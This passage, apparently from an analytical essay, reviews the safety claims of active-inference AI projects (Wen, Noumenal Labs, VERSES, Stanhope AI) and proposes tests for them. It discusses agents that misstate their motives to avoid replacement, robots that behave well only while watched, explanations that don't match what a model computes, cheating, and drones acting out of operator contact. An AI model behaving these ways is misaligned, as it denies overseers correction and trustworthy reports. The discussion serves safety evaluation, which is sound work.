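The language models bring back much of the opacity that Wen set out to avoid, because they propose the hypotheses, predict the results of actions, rank the plans and decide whether a preference has been met. Wen warns that models trained by Constitutional AI may learn to produce safe-sounding answers that don't reflect their behaviour, and lists such "language games" among the challenges for the new framework too. An overseer could still search the written record and compare the stated plan with what the agent did, but couldn't tell from the text alone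 whether an explanation describes the computation that produced the action.

Wen tested none of this and describes the work as conceptual. Wen proposes experiments on ARC, Chollet's collection of abstract puzzles, to measure how agents respond to feedback mid-task and whether their preferences drift. A third measure would score how human-like the agents' written reasoning looks, so a convincing explanation could score higher than a true one. A more informative test would be to edit one preference, check whether the agent's behaviour changes accordingly, and then repeat the test with a different language model.

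The paper also predicts that agents under competitive pressure will conserve resources, form coalitions and act to preserve themselves. Wen recommends watching for "survival strategies" among obsolete agents due for replacement. As a safeguard, Wen proposes requiring agents to state such goals in plain language as extensions of the preferences people gave them. This would catch an agent that described its motives accurately, but an agent trying to avoid replacement would have a reason to misstate them.

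### Noumenal Labs and a shared picture of the world

Another company with roots in active inference rejects language as the foundation for mutual understanding. Ramstead, Pattisapu and colleagues (2025), in *Noumenal Labs White Paper*, call current AI systems "word models" and argue that language represents both the world and human thought poorly. They point out that psychologists regard people's spoken explanations of their own behaviour as among their least reliable data, because people often invent the reasons afterwards. If so, a robot's sentences about its beliefs deserve similar suspicion, which counts against Wen's design.

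Noumenal Labs wants machines to represent the world as objects that affect one another, as people do. The argument has these steps:

1. According to the free-energy principle, anything that persists comes to model its environment.
2. People evolved among medium-sized objects such as rocks and balls, so human thought builds on simple models of how such objects move and collide.
3. Science extends and corrects these intuitive models, so its descriptions of everyday objects show engineers what structure to build in.
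4. A machine with the same kind of model would understand the world in the same terms as people, which the paper calls "a prerequisite for authentic alignment".

The first step adds little, since the principle also applies to stones, which don't think about objects. The engineering proposal doesn't depend on it. Models made of separate objects are easier to inspect, and an engineer can combine familiar parts to predict a new situation. For example, someone who knows how a ball bounces and how a ramp slopes can predict what will happen when the ball lands on the ramp. AXIOM's success in some games modestly supports building in objects, though AXIOM is a different company's system.

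The fourth step has a gap as an argument about alignment, because the white paper doesn't explain how the machine would come to share people's goals. The paper calls a shared model a prerequisite, which may be true, but a shared model doesn't guarantee shared goals. Two chess players can share an excellent model of the board and want opposite results. The paper's example of an object is a basketball, defined by the way it bounces and the fact that people can hold or throw it. A robot could know all of that without knowing whose ball it was or whether it had permission to take it.

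Noumenal Labs classifies objects by their Markov blankets, meaning by how they interact with their surroundings, regardless of what happens inside them. This simplification is useful for basketballs and volumes of gas, but for an AI system it could hide the most important difference. A robot that respects its owner and a robot that behaves well only while its owner is watching may have identical records of interaction until the owner leaves the house. To tell them apart beforehand, someone would need to look inside them or test them in situations where their behaviour would differ.

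Ramstead and colleagues also want agents to act "like little scientists", experimenting on the world to test their causal models. They set no limits on which experiments agents may try, although some, such as breaking glass to learn about it, cause damage. They say they want to augment people without replacing them, and they suggest applications in video games, robot training and financial analysis. They report no experiments of their own, so the white paper supports a research programme but doesn't establish that the resulting agents would be safe.

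### The letter to OpenAI

VERSES made the boldest claims. On 19 December 2023 it took out a full-page advertisement in *The New York Times*, which its *The Science and Standards Behind the Breakthrough* later described as an open letter to OpenAI's board. OpenAI had promised in its charter to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building general AI first, and to start assisting it. VERSES asked for that assistance in *An Open Letter to the Board of Directors at OpenAI*, signed by René. The letter also quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had said in Cambridge the month before that "we need another breakthrough" to reach general AI.

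René wrote that VERSES had achieved "a significant internal breakthrough" that made active inference practical at scale. According to the letter, the new agents matched and often surpassed the best deep learning systems while using orders of magnitude less data. In a more cautious press release issued the same day, VERSES (2023) said the agents "may soon be able to match and surpass" leading systems and promised to share validation tests in the coming months. Wright (2023), in *Claiming 'significant breakthrough,' AI company seeks support from OpenAI*, reported the claim and the invitation to collaborate.

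To qualify for help under the charter, a project had to be both aligned with human values and close to general AI. The letter included no measurements of either, though it invited OpenAI to evaluate the work, and René conceded that VERSES was still in the early stages. The safety case consisted of claims that the method's decisions were transparent, that its agents were easier to align and govern, and that they had "a natural drive toward homeostasis" which would lead them to live in harmony with others.

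Homeostasis means keeping certain quantities within a range, as the body does with its temperature. Whether it benefits anyone else depends on which quantities the agent regulates and how. A robot that keeps its battery between 40% and 80% might unplug a freezer to use its socket. Tapeworms regulate themselves successfully while harming their hosts. An agent would live in harmony with people only if its goal prior gave weight to their needs, so a drive to homeostasis can't replace a well-chosen goal.

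VERSES published its comparison of AXIOM with two deep learning agents 17 months after the letter. AXIOM's scores support part of the claim about data, but only for simple games that the company's own team designed. They don't support the claim about matching the best deep learning systems in general, and the comparison didn't measure alignment, governability or harmony with others.

### The end of AI work at VERSES

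Stock Analysis' *VERSES AI Inc. (NEO:VERS)* lists revenue of $155,000 and a loss of about $43 million for the year it labels 2024. Revenue was $1.97 million the year before.

In February 2026, René and his co-founder Dan Mapes resigned from their jobs and the board. VERSES cited "personal reasons" and appointed David Scott, a former interim marketing chief at Amazon Web Services, as interim chief executive. Scott promised to turn the company's research into products and to look for revenue quickly, starting with financial services.

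Four months later, on 18 June, VERSES (2026) announced that it would end its AI research and development and look for another line of business. The board cited limited capital, capital market conditions, the state of product development, and the time the company would need to start selling products and earning revenue. Scott said that VERSES had tried to raise money, merge with a partner or sell assets, but could not complete a deal.

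VERSES's president, James Hendrickson, and its chief technology officer, Hari Thiruvengada, resigned over disagreements with the board, including one about unpaid wages. The company also accepted Friston's resignation as chief science officer. The announcement gave no reason for his resignation, so it is not evidence against active inference. Friston also co-founded Stanhope AI, which continued to develop the method.

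Stockwatch's *Verses AI suspended by Cboe* (2026) reports that Cboe Canada suspended trading in the company's shares the next day and began a 90-day review of whether to delist them. At the last price, the shares were worth about C$3.7 million in total. The review period ended in September 2026, but neither the exchange nor VERSES appears to have published the outcome.

The closure is weak evidence against active inference, because companies with good methods run out of money too. Suppose a company like VERSES would fail 70% of the time if its method were sound and 90% of the time if it weren't. By Bayes' rule, someone who was 50% confident that the method was sound should lower that to 44% after the closure. The "state of product development" is more relevant than the lack of capital, since it suggests that the research was hard to turn into a product customers would buy. But the difficulty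 could have come from the method, the management or the choice of product, and the announcement doesn't show which.

The same reasoning applies to the company's press releases. A business that needs investors will announce a breakthrough if it has one and may well announce one if it only hopes for one. If the probability of an announcement is 95% in the first case and 90% in the second, the announcement should raise a 50% belief that the breakthrough is real to only 51%. The 2023 release listed the risk that the evidence for its claims would prove inaccurate. Such warnings are ordinary legal caution, not a sign of bad faith, but this one shows why investors and safety researchers need to see the underlying tests.

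### Stanhope AI's drones

Rosalyn Moran, a computational neuroscientist, founded Stanhope AI with Friston in 2023 as a spin-out from University College London and King's College London. The company raised $8 million in February 2026 in a round led by the investment firm Frontline Ventures. *Stanhope AI secures $8m to accelerate next‑generation, brain‑inspired intelligence* (2026), published by University College London's commercialisation company, UCLB, adds that Stanhope AI had raised £2.3 million in 2024 and would use the new money for field trials in several industries.

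Stanhope wants machines to learn about their surroundings as they move, using an onboard computer instead of a distant data centre. UCLB's *Advanced Autonomous Control of Robots and Drones using Active Inference AI* describes the first demonstrator, a drone that gathers the information it needs to fly safely to a destination a person has chosen. In *Stanhope AI raises $8M for a new approach to AI*, Lunden (2026) reports that the company has released recordings of drones finding their way around obstacles in unfamiliar places. Moran told Lunden that robotics and drone companies were already testing the technology, but didn't name them.

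These demonstrations make it credible that active inference can steer a drone. They don't establish Stanhope's belief that it does so more reliably than other methods, because the announcements from Stanhope and its investors don't include a success rate, a number of crashes or a comparison with a conventional navigation system. An investor's description of the technology as "production-ready", paraphrased in The Next Web's *Stanhope AI raises $8M to build adaptive AI for robotics and defence* (2026), doesn't provide those data.

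Moran describes the aim as "a system with fundamental agency", meaning an AI that can act to understand its world. In active inference terms, such a drone assigns value to information and chooses some of its movements to get it. A person can still set the drone's goal, as in the demonstrator, where a person chose the destination. But this kind of agency makes the route harder to predict, because the drone may leave the direct path to look at something. A company that advertises agency should therefore be able to specify which detours the drone will never take.

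The planned uses make this more urgent. *Stanhope AI*, a profile by the investor Paladin Capital Group, promotes "trusted physical AI" for "contested, communications-denied environments", where an enemy may be jamming radio signals. One of the firm's partners told Lunden that war zones are full of surprises and offer no chance to train for millions of hours. Learning on the spot would be valuable there, but if a drone's operators can't reach it, they can't correct its goal or switch it off.

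Suppose a drone is about to drop a crate of supplies, with a 30% chance of hitting someone, and the payoffs are the same as for the robot that was unsure whether to throw out some papers. Waiting for a reliable operator's decision is again worth 0.7. If the radio link is cut, the drone can only drop the crate, which is worth 0.1, or turn back, which is worth 0, so it drops the crate. If the designer had set the value of hitting someone at −3 instead of −2, the drone would have turned back.

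A designer could instead require the drone to turn back whenever it loses contact. Many civilian users would probably accept the occasional wasted trip. But in a war, the enemy could then defeat every such drone by jamming its radio, so military buyers have a strong reason to want drones that carry on. The published accounts of Stanhope's technology cover navigation, and none describes a drone that selects targets. They also don't explain what its drones do when they lose contact with an operator, though that behavior matters more for controllability than the theory of the brain behind the software.

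### The tests these systems haven't faced

Outside groups now test language-model agents for misbehaviour, as Gray Swan does in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026). Customers can use such results to compare products, and developers can use them to check whether a change has helped.

No comparable results appear to exist for AXIOM, Noumenal Labs' models or Stanhope's drones, and Wen's framework is still a proposal. This is partly because most of these systems couldn't take the tests. AXIOM, for example, can't read instructions, so it can't be tested for falsely reporting that it followed them. The lack of known misbehaviour is therefore not evidence that active inference would remain safe in a system with the abilities of a language-model agent.

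Wen's design is the easiest to test, because it would use a language model and could attempt the same tasks. Its behaviour would probably depend heavily on which model it used, so a fair experiment would run the same model with and without the framework. If the model cheated in 4% of runs on its own and the framework cut that to 2%, researchers would need about 1,100 runs of each version to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

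Drones need physical versions of these tests. Researchers could give a drone an easy way to make its sensors show that it had arrived, such as hovering beside a transmitter that sends false position signals, and see whether it still flew to the destination. They could also change the destination in mid-flight, order it to land, or cut the radio link just before a correction was due. A few successful flights wouldn't be enough, because even after 100 such trials without a fault, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. Showing the rate was below 1% would take about 300 trials in a row without a failure.
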